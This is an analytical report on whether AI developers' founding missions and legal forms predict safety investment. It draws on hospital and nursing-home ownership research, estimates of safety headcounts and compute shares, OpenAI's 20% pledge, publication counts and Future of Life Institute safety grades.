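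Private equity buyouts of for-profit companies increase the pressure for profit without changing the legal form. The buyers are investment firms that typically borrow heavily to acquire a company and want high returns within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 nursing homes that were for-profit from the start, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. After the buyouts, nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%. Among short-stay Medicare patients, who are mostly elderly, going to one of these homes raised the risk of death by 11%. That estimate relies on patients' distance from the homes. A simpler comparison gave only about 2%, partly because the homes took healthier patients after the buyout.

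Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar ones, as Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity Firms*. The number of full-time employees fell by 11.6% relative to the comparison group, and emergency room deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%. Private equity firms have tended to buy financially healthier hospitals, so these were not simply failing ones.

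Other buyout studies are less negative. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covered more than 21 million Medicare patients, linked buyouts to lower mortality from heart attacks and found no significant differences for four other conditions. *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in staffing or deaths across 11,470 homes, but the private equity homes were less likely to have a week's supply of masks and gowns. This may be the closest parallel in this research to work on catastrophic AI risk, because protective equipment brings no financial return until there is an emergency.

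On balance, the buyouts suggest that stronger pressure for profit can reduce staffing without any change in legal form. A conventional AI developer could likewise cut safety staff after a change of owner or a new demand for returns, and a study of legal form alone would not explain why.

### Benefit corporations and foundation-owned companies

Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders, while Anthropic and OpenAI have investors who expect a return. Benefit corporations and foundation-owned companies are therefore more like these two developers, but the evidence on their spending is weaker.

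Research on benefit corporations has looked at documents more than at budgets. Murray collected data on whether they file the reports that many state laws require and discusses noncompliance as well as defects in the rules. A company that doesn't report on its purpose may still pursue it, so this is weak evidence about spending, but it suggests that the form alone does not produce much information. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), by the law professor Jens Dammann, adds that investor pressure could lead a listed PBC to abandon its social goals in practice without amending its charter. Critics go further and see the form as a disguise for ordinary profit-seeking, a view that Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) describe in *The Future or Fancy?*

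None of this tests whether PBCs spend more on their stated purpose than similar companies do. A test would also have to account for selection, because founders who already intend to spend on a public purpose have more reason to choose that legal form.

Companies controlled by foundations, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the watchmaker Rolex, have a longer record. A foundation has no owners who can take the profits, and it often holds its company for decades. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) used Danish data to examine whether this leads companies to plan further ahead. They found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) adds that such companies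 tend to pay their employees well and dismiss them less often.

This is the most encouraging evidence for nonprofit control, but it has limits. The index combines several kinds of behavior and does not isolate research or spending for the public's benefit. Founders are also more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable, so some of the stability may predate the foundation's ownership. According to the review, foundation ownership needs good governance to succeed. A foundation that keeps managers for longer can protect poor executives from investors as well as careful ones.

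### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Picone and colleagues expected for-profit hospitals to cut the kinds of quality that patients cannot observe, and the rise in later deaths fits that prediction. Families can see whether a nurse answers the bell, and inspectors visit care homes, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer would notice if it canceled a safety experiment. This should make the gap between public-purpose and profit-seeking organizations wider in AI than in health care.

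It also protects managers with a public mission from scrutiny. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found that nonprofit hospitals have larger boards with less industry expertise, and that their chief executives' pay and job security depend less on performance. A nonprofit board at an AI developer might fail to notice that safety work had shrunk or was achieving little. This is a reason to predict a smaller gap.

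Quality that outsiders can't easily see is also hard to measure. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* follows 429 American agencies that changed owners. After three years, their quality ratings had risen by almost half a star, partly because of gains on measures the agencies reported themselves, but hospital admissions among their patients had not changed. If AI developers report their own safety figures, an apparent improvement may likewise come from how they report rather than from safer systems.

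Most nursing care benefits the resident, who can in principle choose another home. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe mainly benefits people who are not the developer's customers. The nearest equivalents in a hospital are social work and emergency care for people who can't pay. The 2023 hospital draft found that converted hospitals cut these services. This difference should widen the spending gap between ownership forms in AI for work on catastrophic risk, but less so for the reliability work that customers pay for.

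Inspections push the worst care homes to improve, which probably narrows the gap between for-profit and nonprofit homes. AI developers face fewer such checks, so the gap between them could be wider. But regulation also pushes nonprofits to do more. According to the hospital draft, American nonprofit hospitals had to provide many of the services in question to keep their federal tax exemption. A PBC has no tax exemption to lose if it neglects safety. To the extent that tax rules, rather than mission or legal form, produced the hospital results, those results overstate what a special legal form will do for AI safety.

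More nursing usually means better care, so a nursing home with a mission knows what to spend money on. AI developers are less sure which safety research will work, and one that sincerely cares about safety might decide that spending more on it would do little good. Spending should therefore be a less reliable sign of a developer's mission, and the gap in spending between mission-driven developers and others could be narrower than in nursing homes, or even reversed.

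Nursing homes compete mainly with others nearby, and a rival is unlikely to make a home's service obsolete within months. Frontier AI developers face that risk, and they need far more outside capital. The Medicaid figures suggest that a staffing gap can persist when revenue is low, but they don't show whether it would persist in a race like the one in AI. Ronald and colleagues observe that where for-profit homes dominate, some nonprofits begin to behave like commercial competitors. Mission-driven AI developers have many commercial rivals, so the gap in safety spending should be smaller than it would be in a market where nonprofits set the standard.

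Together, these differences suggest a larger gap between ownership forms in safety work that only outsiders value, and a smaller gap in safety as a whole. They give little reason to expect PBC status alone to have much effect. Research on foundation-owned companies gives somewhat more support for an effect of nonprofit control, but no study covers a nonprofit that controls a company competing for investment on this scale.

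Outsiders would struggle to detect an effect among AI developers as small as the 11% advantage in nursing homes, which researchers needed dozens of studies to establish. In the invented laboratory with 100 catastrophic-risk staff among 2,000 employees, the same advantage would mean 11 more people and would raise their share of staff from 5% to 5.55%. A disagreement over whether to count 11 people as safety staff would be enough to hide it.

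## Counts of safety staff at each developer

Published counts of safety staff at AI developers vary widely. Counts for OpenAI range from 15 to about 200, depending on who counted and which jobs they included. OpenAI and Anthropic name their safety teams but have not told outside assessors how many people work in them.

### How many people work on safety

The broadest count comes from a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson called the figures "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

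Mentat puts roughly 200 of these people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It gives no separate figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but subtracting from the total leaves about 170 for the two combined. This estimate is unreliable because the 200 is rounded and may come from a different report than the total.

It is also unclear whom Olson counted. Mentat describes the method as undisclosed and notes that a "safety" role could mean alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy, or trust and safety (mostly dealing with abuse by users). If Olson included trust-and-safety staff, the figure of 373 overstates the number of people working on catastrophic risk.

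Six months earlier, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted a narrower group and got much smaller numbers, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in a new safety team at Meta. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The count covers teams that work full-time on technical safety research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A separate list of governance and policy staff has 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and omits Anthropic. After a reader objected to the uneven coverage of developers, McAleese agreed to add more developers.

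McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles, research agendas and published work, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organization. Several readers thought the guesses for the big developers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. When another was surprised by the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese conceded that they could be underestimates, since both companies were growing fast and many of their staff work on safety only some of the time.

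A third reader argued from past revisions that the 2025 total is probably too low by 50% to 100%, but a change in method weakens the argument. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical safety researchers were active in 2016, and by 2025 the estimate for that same year had risen to more than 100. The reader inferred that each new edition finds people whom the last one missed. But McAleese's new method assumes that every organization has always been as large as it is now, which alone would raise the figure for 2016, even if nobody had been missed.

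Even doubling the figures would bring OpenAI only to 30, less than a sixth of the 200 in the later count. Six months of hiring can't explain much of the rest, so the two counts must rest on different definitions. OpenAI's own description of its work suggests that 15 is too low even for technical research. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and oversight and control. Fifteen people would be fewer than two for each, unless some researchers work on several. Departures may explain part of the low figure. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of general AI had left by August 2024.

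The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies to describe each team that worked mainly on technical safety research, to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and to give the approximate number of researchers and research engineers, counting each person once. Five of the nine companies in its index returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number. It reported 10 or more technical staff in a "Safety Center" that works on product safety, for example by stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

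Anthropic has the clearest founding mission of these companies, but it gave no headcounts when asked for numbers. It replied that it had multiple safety teams, in line with its "mission and origin as a safety research lab", and named four of them. A conventional company with no such mission did supply a number.

| Developer | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute survey, 2026 |
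| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | About 200 | Teams named, no number |
| Anthropic | 40 technical | About 170 together with Google DeepMind, by subtraction | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical (a reader said 40+), 10 governance | Included in the figure for Anthropic | No answer shown |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three | Survey not returned |
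| Meta | 5 technical | Not covered | Teams named, no number |
| Z.ai | Not listed | Not covered | 10+ technical, on product safety |

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no figure in any of the three sources.

### What to divide by

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on total headcount, which varies for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if a hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 employees and a company has 5,000, mostly because it has a large sales force, 100 safety researchers would be 10% of the laboratory's staff but 2% of the company's.

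Now suppose that the laboratory and the company each have 400 researchers, including those who work on safety. Safety researchers then make up 25% of the research staff at both. If the company hires 40 more safety researchers, it has more than the laboratory, and they make up 32% of its research staff but still only 2.8% of all its staff.

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, studied the vacancies that leading developers advertised in early March 2026. Few of Google DeepMind's vacancies involved sales, because Google's sales organization sells its Gemini models, while Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own salespeople. Safety researchers would therefore make up a larger share of staff at Google DeepMind than at the other two, even if all three had the same numbers of safety researchers and other technical staff.

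Other choices about what to do in-house have the same effect. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, work that other developers tend to contract out. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips and 15 for a consumer device, while Anthropic, which doesn't develop chips, had none in chip design.

The share of research staff who work on safety would be a fairer measure. A developer could assign its researchers to making its models either safer or more capable, so how it divides them comes close to the choice that a founding mission is supposed to influence. The measure isn't perfect, because a developer that also does robotics, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, would have a lower share than one that only trains language models.

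None of the available counts gives the share of researchers who work on safety at any developer, because none includes the total number of researchers. Even complete answers to the Future of Life Institute's question would have given only the number of safety researchers. Denain and Hutcheson report that research roles make up 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they don't count safety roles separately. They also warn that vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff, because a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

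### What rapid hiring does to the shares

OpenAI planned in March 2026 to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). It must have had a little over 4,000 employees at the time. If 200 of them worked on safety, they made up just under 5% of its staff. At 8,000 employees, the same 200 would make up 2.5%.

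To keep the share of its staff who work on safety steady, OpenAI would have to add nearly 200 safety staff. Its vacancies suggest that this would be difficult. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work made up 28% of OpenAI's openings in March, up from 18% a year earlier. If the new staff matched the mix of vacancies, fewer than 280 of them would be researchers, and about 70% of those researchers would have to work on safety. That percentage would be lower if OpenAI filled some safety jobs with non-researchers, such as engineers or policy specialists.

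Anthropic's job openings have also shifted toward sales and related work, which rose from 17% to 31% of the total over the year. Technical jobs that help customers use AI grew fastest, from 5% to 11%. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. To match the 3.4% average that Olson found across four companies, Anthropic would have needed about 180 safety staff by then, more than the 170 or so left over for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in March.

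These falling shares would show that the companies have become more commercial, but not that safety research has shrunk relative to other research. The only hint of that is indirect. McAleese estimated that the number of people in technical safety research, at universities and nonprofits as well as companies, was growing by 21% a year, and a reader compared this with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year in capabilities research. If a developer's own teams grew at 21% and 35%, safety would fall from 10% of its researchers to about 9% in a year. That would be a much smaller drop than in safety's share of all staff, which could halve if the workforce doubled.

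Reorganizations make it even harder to track changes in safety staffing over time. Miao (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under a single vice president for research and safety after the head of safety systems left in July 2026. OpenAI said it wanted to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases. If that works, more safety work will take place inside teams that build models, where a count by team name will miss it. If it fails, that count could stay level while people with safety titles spend their days on product launches.

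### Whether mission-founded developers employ a larger share

The two counts differ on which of the three leading developers has the most safety staff. In McAleese's figures, Anthropic has the most, followed by Google DeepMind and then OpenAI, which has 18% of the three companies' technical safety staff. The two companies founded with a mission therefore rank first and last, with the conventional one between them. In Olson's figures, as Mentat reports them, OpenAI has more safety staff than the other three companies in the count combined.

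Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind, 40 people to 30, is too small to mean much, and it disappears if the reader who put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40 was right. Google DeepMind's total headcount also leaves out the people who sell its models, so Anthropic could easily have more safety staff but a smaller share of all staff working on safety.

Olson's count allows a rough comparison of OpenAI with the other three companies. Safety staff made up just under 5% of OpenAI's workforce and 2.5% of the others' combined workforce (about 170 of slightly fewer than 7,000 people). This difference is consistent with an effect of OpenAI's mission or nonprofit control, but the 2.5% combines Anthropic with Google DeepMind and xAI, and the published figures fit either a low or a high share at Anthropic. A low share would count against the claim that mission and legal form predict investment in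 safety, while a high share would mean that Google DeepMind's was very low, which would support the claim.

These disagreements are too small to account for the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Even McAleese's count of 15 safety staff at OpenAI is five times the three reported at xAI. By Olson's figures, xAI would have matched OpenAI's share of staff working on safety only if it had about 60 employees in total, and it was advertising 27 jobs in training data alone. The Future of Life Institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in mid-2026.

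Meta probably has a smaller share of all staff in catastrophic-risk work than Anthropic does. McAleese's figures are 5 people at Meta and 40 at Anthropic, and Meta's total workforce is many times larger. But most of Meta's employees run social networks and sell advertising, which badly distorts a comparison by share of staff. The figure for Meta also covers only a single team set up in 2025, whereas Meta told the Future of Life Institute about two, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for AI security. Meta would need eight times as many people as McAleese counted to match Anthropic's 40. An undercount that large seems unlikely, but the two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13.

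Even this clear case supports a link between mission and safety staffing only if Musk's warnings about AI don't count as a founding mission. Counting founders' beliefs would make it evidence against the link, but would also move Google DeepMind into the mission group, which would help explain why its safety team is about as large as Anthropic's in McAleese's count.

Legal form is even harder to test with these numbers, because neither count includes Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, the two start-ups that could help separate it from mission. Including Safe Superintelligence would also be difficult, because it could plausibly report 100% of its staff as safety staff.

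## How much computing power goes to safety work

Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have published an estimate of the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports a share of about 6% for July 13–20, 2026. This is a share of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, which excludes running the Claude models for customers. Research driven by AI systems took about 12% over the same days.

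The 6% is based on the purpose of the work and the 12% on who does it. An AI agent's work on a safety experiment could count toward both, so the two shares can't simply be added.

Anthropic released the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, shortly after Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements. Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. It calls its numbers a snapshot and expects them to change if developers coordinate a slowdown. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers, but it produced this estimate itself.

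A single week can be atypical, because developers train and test models in bursts, which can change the share of computing that goes to safety without any change in policy. Suppose a developer normally uses 1,000 units of research computing a week, 60 of them (6%) for safety. If it starts a large training run and uses 1,500 units, the same 60 units make up only 4%. If it instead doubles its safety work to 120 units to test a model before release, the share rises to about 11%.

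The estimate shows that safety took a small part of Anthropic's research computing during one week in mid-July, but not what the average was for the year or whether the share was rising or falling. That week came before Anthropic's stock market listing, so a later estimate by the same method would help test whether commercial pressure reduces the share.

### Converting a share of research into a share of the total

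Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. By that estimate, research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing, so 6% of research computing would be about 3.6% of the total.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives more recent figures from the company's prospectus. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers. If research took two-thirds of the total, safety work used 4%, or about $360 million. If research took half, safety work used about $270 million. Both estimates assume that the week in July was typical and that an hour of computing costs the same whatever its purpose.

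These conversions put Anthropic slightly below the 5% of all computing that Gan's models set aside for safety.

Two companies can devote the same share of their research computing power to safety, yet that can be a different share of each company's total. Epoch AI has comparable spending figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. It doesn't list safety spending separately for either, so the last column of the table is hypothetical for both.

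| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Research as a share of both | 6% of research as a share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | 60% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 4.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 5.7% |

Z.ai would have the highest share of its total computing going to safety, but only because it had few customers to serve. Anthropic's estimated safety computing in the first half of 2026 cost more than all of Z.ai's research computing a year earlier. If safety research needs a minimum scale to be useful, the absolute amount matters as well as the share.

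Safety's share of computing can also fall while the amount used for safety grows. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's research computing quadrupled in a year and safety's share of it halved from 6% to 3%, the amount used for safety would still double. To keep the share at 6%, Anthropic would have to find four times as much useful safety work for its computers each year.

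### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI, then under nonprofit control, promised this work 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. The promise was unusually specific for an AI developer.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month as OpenAI dissolved the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the anonymous accounts, although he gave no numbers.

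These reports came less than a year into the four-year period, and the pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have intended to provide most of the compute later. The wording also left the amount unclear. It could have meant a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, running for four years, or a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, which is a quarter as much. "Secured" might also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

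On any of these readings, the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing, which becomes a smaller share as the company's total grows. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year when it made the pledge and the total tripled every year.

| Year of the pledge | Total computing | A fifth of the original chips, running all year | A fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years |
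| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 units (20%) | 5 units (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 units (6.7%) | 5 units (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 units (2.2%) | 5 units (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 units (0.7%) | 5 units (0.2%) |

Over the four years, the more generous reading comes to 2% of all computing and the other to 0.5%. OpenAI's capacity did roughly triple each year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it, measured by the electric power its computers draw, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the capacity two years later.

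In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This version dropped the words "to date", so the amount would apparently grow with the company. But it counted every kind of safety work, whereas the original pledge covered one research problem and came on top of OpenAI's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT. A company could meet the new version largely with work it was already doing, such as filtering harmful requests. No public figures show whether OpenAI met either version.

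The pledge did not set an audited minimum. OpenAI published a number but didn't clearly define the total or appoint an auditor, even though a nonprofit controlled the company.

### Why monitoring costs are a different measure

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

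The amount of computing that monitoring uses depends on how much work the system covers. If OpenAI used 100 units of computing and monitored 10 of them, monitoring would add 2 units, or about 2% of the new total. If it monitored all 100, monitoring would add 20 units, or about 17% of the new total. Neither percentage is a share of research computing, so the 20% does not show that OpenAI devotes more than three times as much to safety as Anthropic.

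Monitoring also uses more computing as activity rises. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes a way of slowing AI development, describes an invented company that uses 19% of its computing to serve customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. When the company moves computing from capability research to serving customers, those shares rise to 51% and 11%. The classifiers' share nearly triples because there is more traffic to screen, but the screening is no stricter, and the classifiers still use only about a fifth as much computing as serving customers does.

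A developer that invents a cheaper monitor can cut monitoring costs without reducing safety. Developers have more choice over research spending, because they can release a model and earn money from it without studying how to control its successors. The research share is therefore a better test of whether a founding mission affects what a company does. Monitoring costs are still part of safety investment, and OpenAI's decision to absorb them is some evidence that it will pay for safety, though it could also be protecting its sales.

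### Definitions and audits

Before the change, the company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 4% of its computing for research that doesn't advance capabilities, such as safety research, and 64% for capability research. It could truthfully report safety as 4% of all computing, as about 6% of research computing, or, if it includes the classifiers, as 8% of all computing. Two developers that made identical choices could therefore report safety shares that differ by a factor of two.

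The research itself is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is building an automated AI researcher partly because it could also work on safety. OpenAI could count some of the project's computing power as safety work, while a skeptic would count all of it as capability research.

Outside researchers have begun to propose common rules. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capability research is unclear. They prefer to count doubtful work as capability research, since companies might otherwise relabel their capability work. Developers would tend to report a lower safety share under this rule than under their own definitions. Anthropic's share might fall below 6%, but a comparison with other developers would be fairer.

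An auditor would then have to check the numbers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would check that the computers they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no others. The second check matters for safety shares too, because a company could make its share look larger by leaving some capability research out of the total.

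Outside evaluators may see evidence that the public does not. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A developer might raise the same objection to publishing a detailed breakdown of computing power by project, but a single percentage for safety would reveal much less.

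### What is missing for other developers

No figure for safety's share of computing power is publicly known for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. For OpenAI, the only known figures are its pledge and the computing power its monitoring uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how they divide their time and how many experiments they run.

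The total computing power a developer uses is easier to estimate than the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates how much OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI use for research and for running models. Outsiders can base such estimates on chips, data centers and rental contracts. But developers can use the same chips to train a more capable model and to test it for dangers, so only they know how much computing power they use for safety.

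### What the figures imply about mission and form

Anthropic has both a founding mission and a special legal form, so even complete figures from Anthropic could not separate their effects. Without a conventional developer for comparison, the 6% of research computing that Anthropic used for safety doesn't show whether either has any effect. If Google DeepMind also used 6%, mission and form would seem to make little difference. A share of 1% there would suggest that they raise the share used for safety, and 12% would be evidence against that.

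An estimated 94% of Anthropic's research computing went to work other than safety, so a safety mission does not necessarily lead a company to devote most of its research computing to safety. This fits the theory that a developer worried about catastrophe may still try to reach advanced AI first. But Anthropic may care more about safety than its use of computing suggests. Much safety research studies existing models, which takes less computing than training new ones, so a company could assign a larger share of its researchers than of its computing to safety.

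The companies that have published numbers are also a biased sample. The 6% estimate, the 20% pledge and the monitoring cost all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two established developers with both a mission and a special legal form. Their missions may make them more willing to publish such numbers, because they want the public to trust them and to judge them on safety. Anthropic also had a more immediate reason, because it was asking its rivals to slow down and needed measurements that they could all use.

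Conventional developers' silence therefore doesn't mean that they use little computing for safety. They may see less benefit in publishing a number that critics could call too low. Mission-driven developers aren't always more open, either, as Anthropic's and Z.ai's answers about headcounts showed.

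## Publication records and independent safety ratings

Outsiders can count a developer's safety papers and grade its published policies even if it discloses nothing about its computing power, so papers and grades can be used to compare more developers than staff or computing figures can. But they are a less direct measure of investment, because a company can spend heavily on safety without publishing the results.

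### Safety's share of published research

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated what share of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerns safety. A program collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini language models used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

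Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone who looked only at current output might rank it level with OpenAI. If publications tracked investment, the decline would be evidence that Anthropic's mission had weakened as the company grew.

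That reading is doubtful because Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program did not search. A reader listed more than a dozen missing posts, including one on detecting lies and another on a joint safety test with OpenAI, and Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic gradually moved safety posts from its main site to the other blog, the method would show a decline that never happened.

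The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one title would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke also warns that a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does.

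A more basic objection is that leading developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects and publishes eight of each. Safety then makes up 50% of its publications but 10% of its research. If the company publishes 16 capability projects the next year, safety drops to 33% of publications, even though staffing hasn't changed. Finke raises a similar possibility for Anthropic, whose product teams may just have become more vocal.

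Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. It does a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models and can publish it freely, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

### Counting safety papers

The Future of Life Institute counts only safety publications, which avoids the problem of unpublished capability research. Its list covers January 2023 to May 2026 and extends one by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but leaves out the documentation that accompanies new models.

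Anthropic published 46 such works, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The list has none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Anthropic's annual count rose from seven in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, even as its safety share fell in Finke's data. Both can be true if Anthropic's other posts grew faster in number. OpenAI's count rose from two to 12 and then fell to nine, so the list offers little evidence that OpenAI was catching up.

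Google DeepMind's total counts against the claim that legal form matters, because the lab is part of a conventional company yet published more safety research than OpenAI and more than the two public benefit corporations' average of 37. The three companies rank in the same order in McAleese's estimates of technical safety staff, but McAleese used published work to make those estimates, so the two sources are not independent.

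Counting publications gives a short note the same weight as a year-long project, and the count depends on what a company lets its researchers publish. Finke, who knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind, says they seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If so, Google DeepMind's 40 publications may understate how much safety research it does.

### The AI Safety Index

The publication count is one of 37 indicators in the Institute's AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts, mostly computer science professors or AI governance specialists, gave letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

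Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

| Developer | Overall score, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
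| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations, average 2.47. The other seven average 0.93.

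The Future of Life Institute published its first index, covering six companies, in November 2024, and further editions in July and December 2025. The top three companies were the same in December 2025 and July 2026. Below them, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The agreement between the last two editions adds little independent support, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over and the panel hardly changed.

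### Could chance explain the ranking?

Nine companies are too few for most statistical tests, but the possible rankings are easy to count. If legal form had nothing to do with the scores, Anthropic and OpenAI would be equally likely to occupy any two of the nine places. Only one of the 36 possible pairs is first and second, so both companies would rank at the top by chance once in 36 times. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of grouping the developers.

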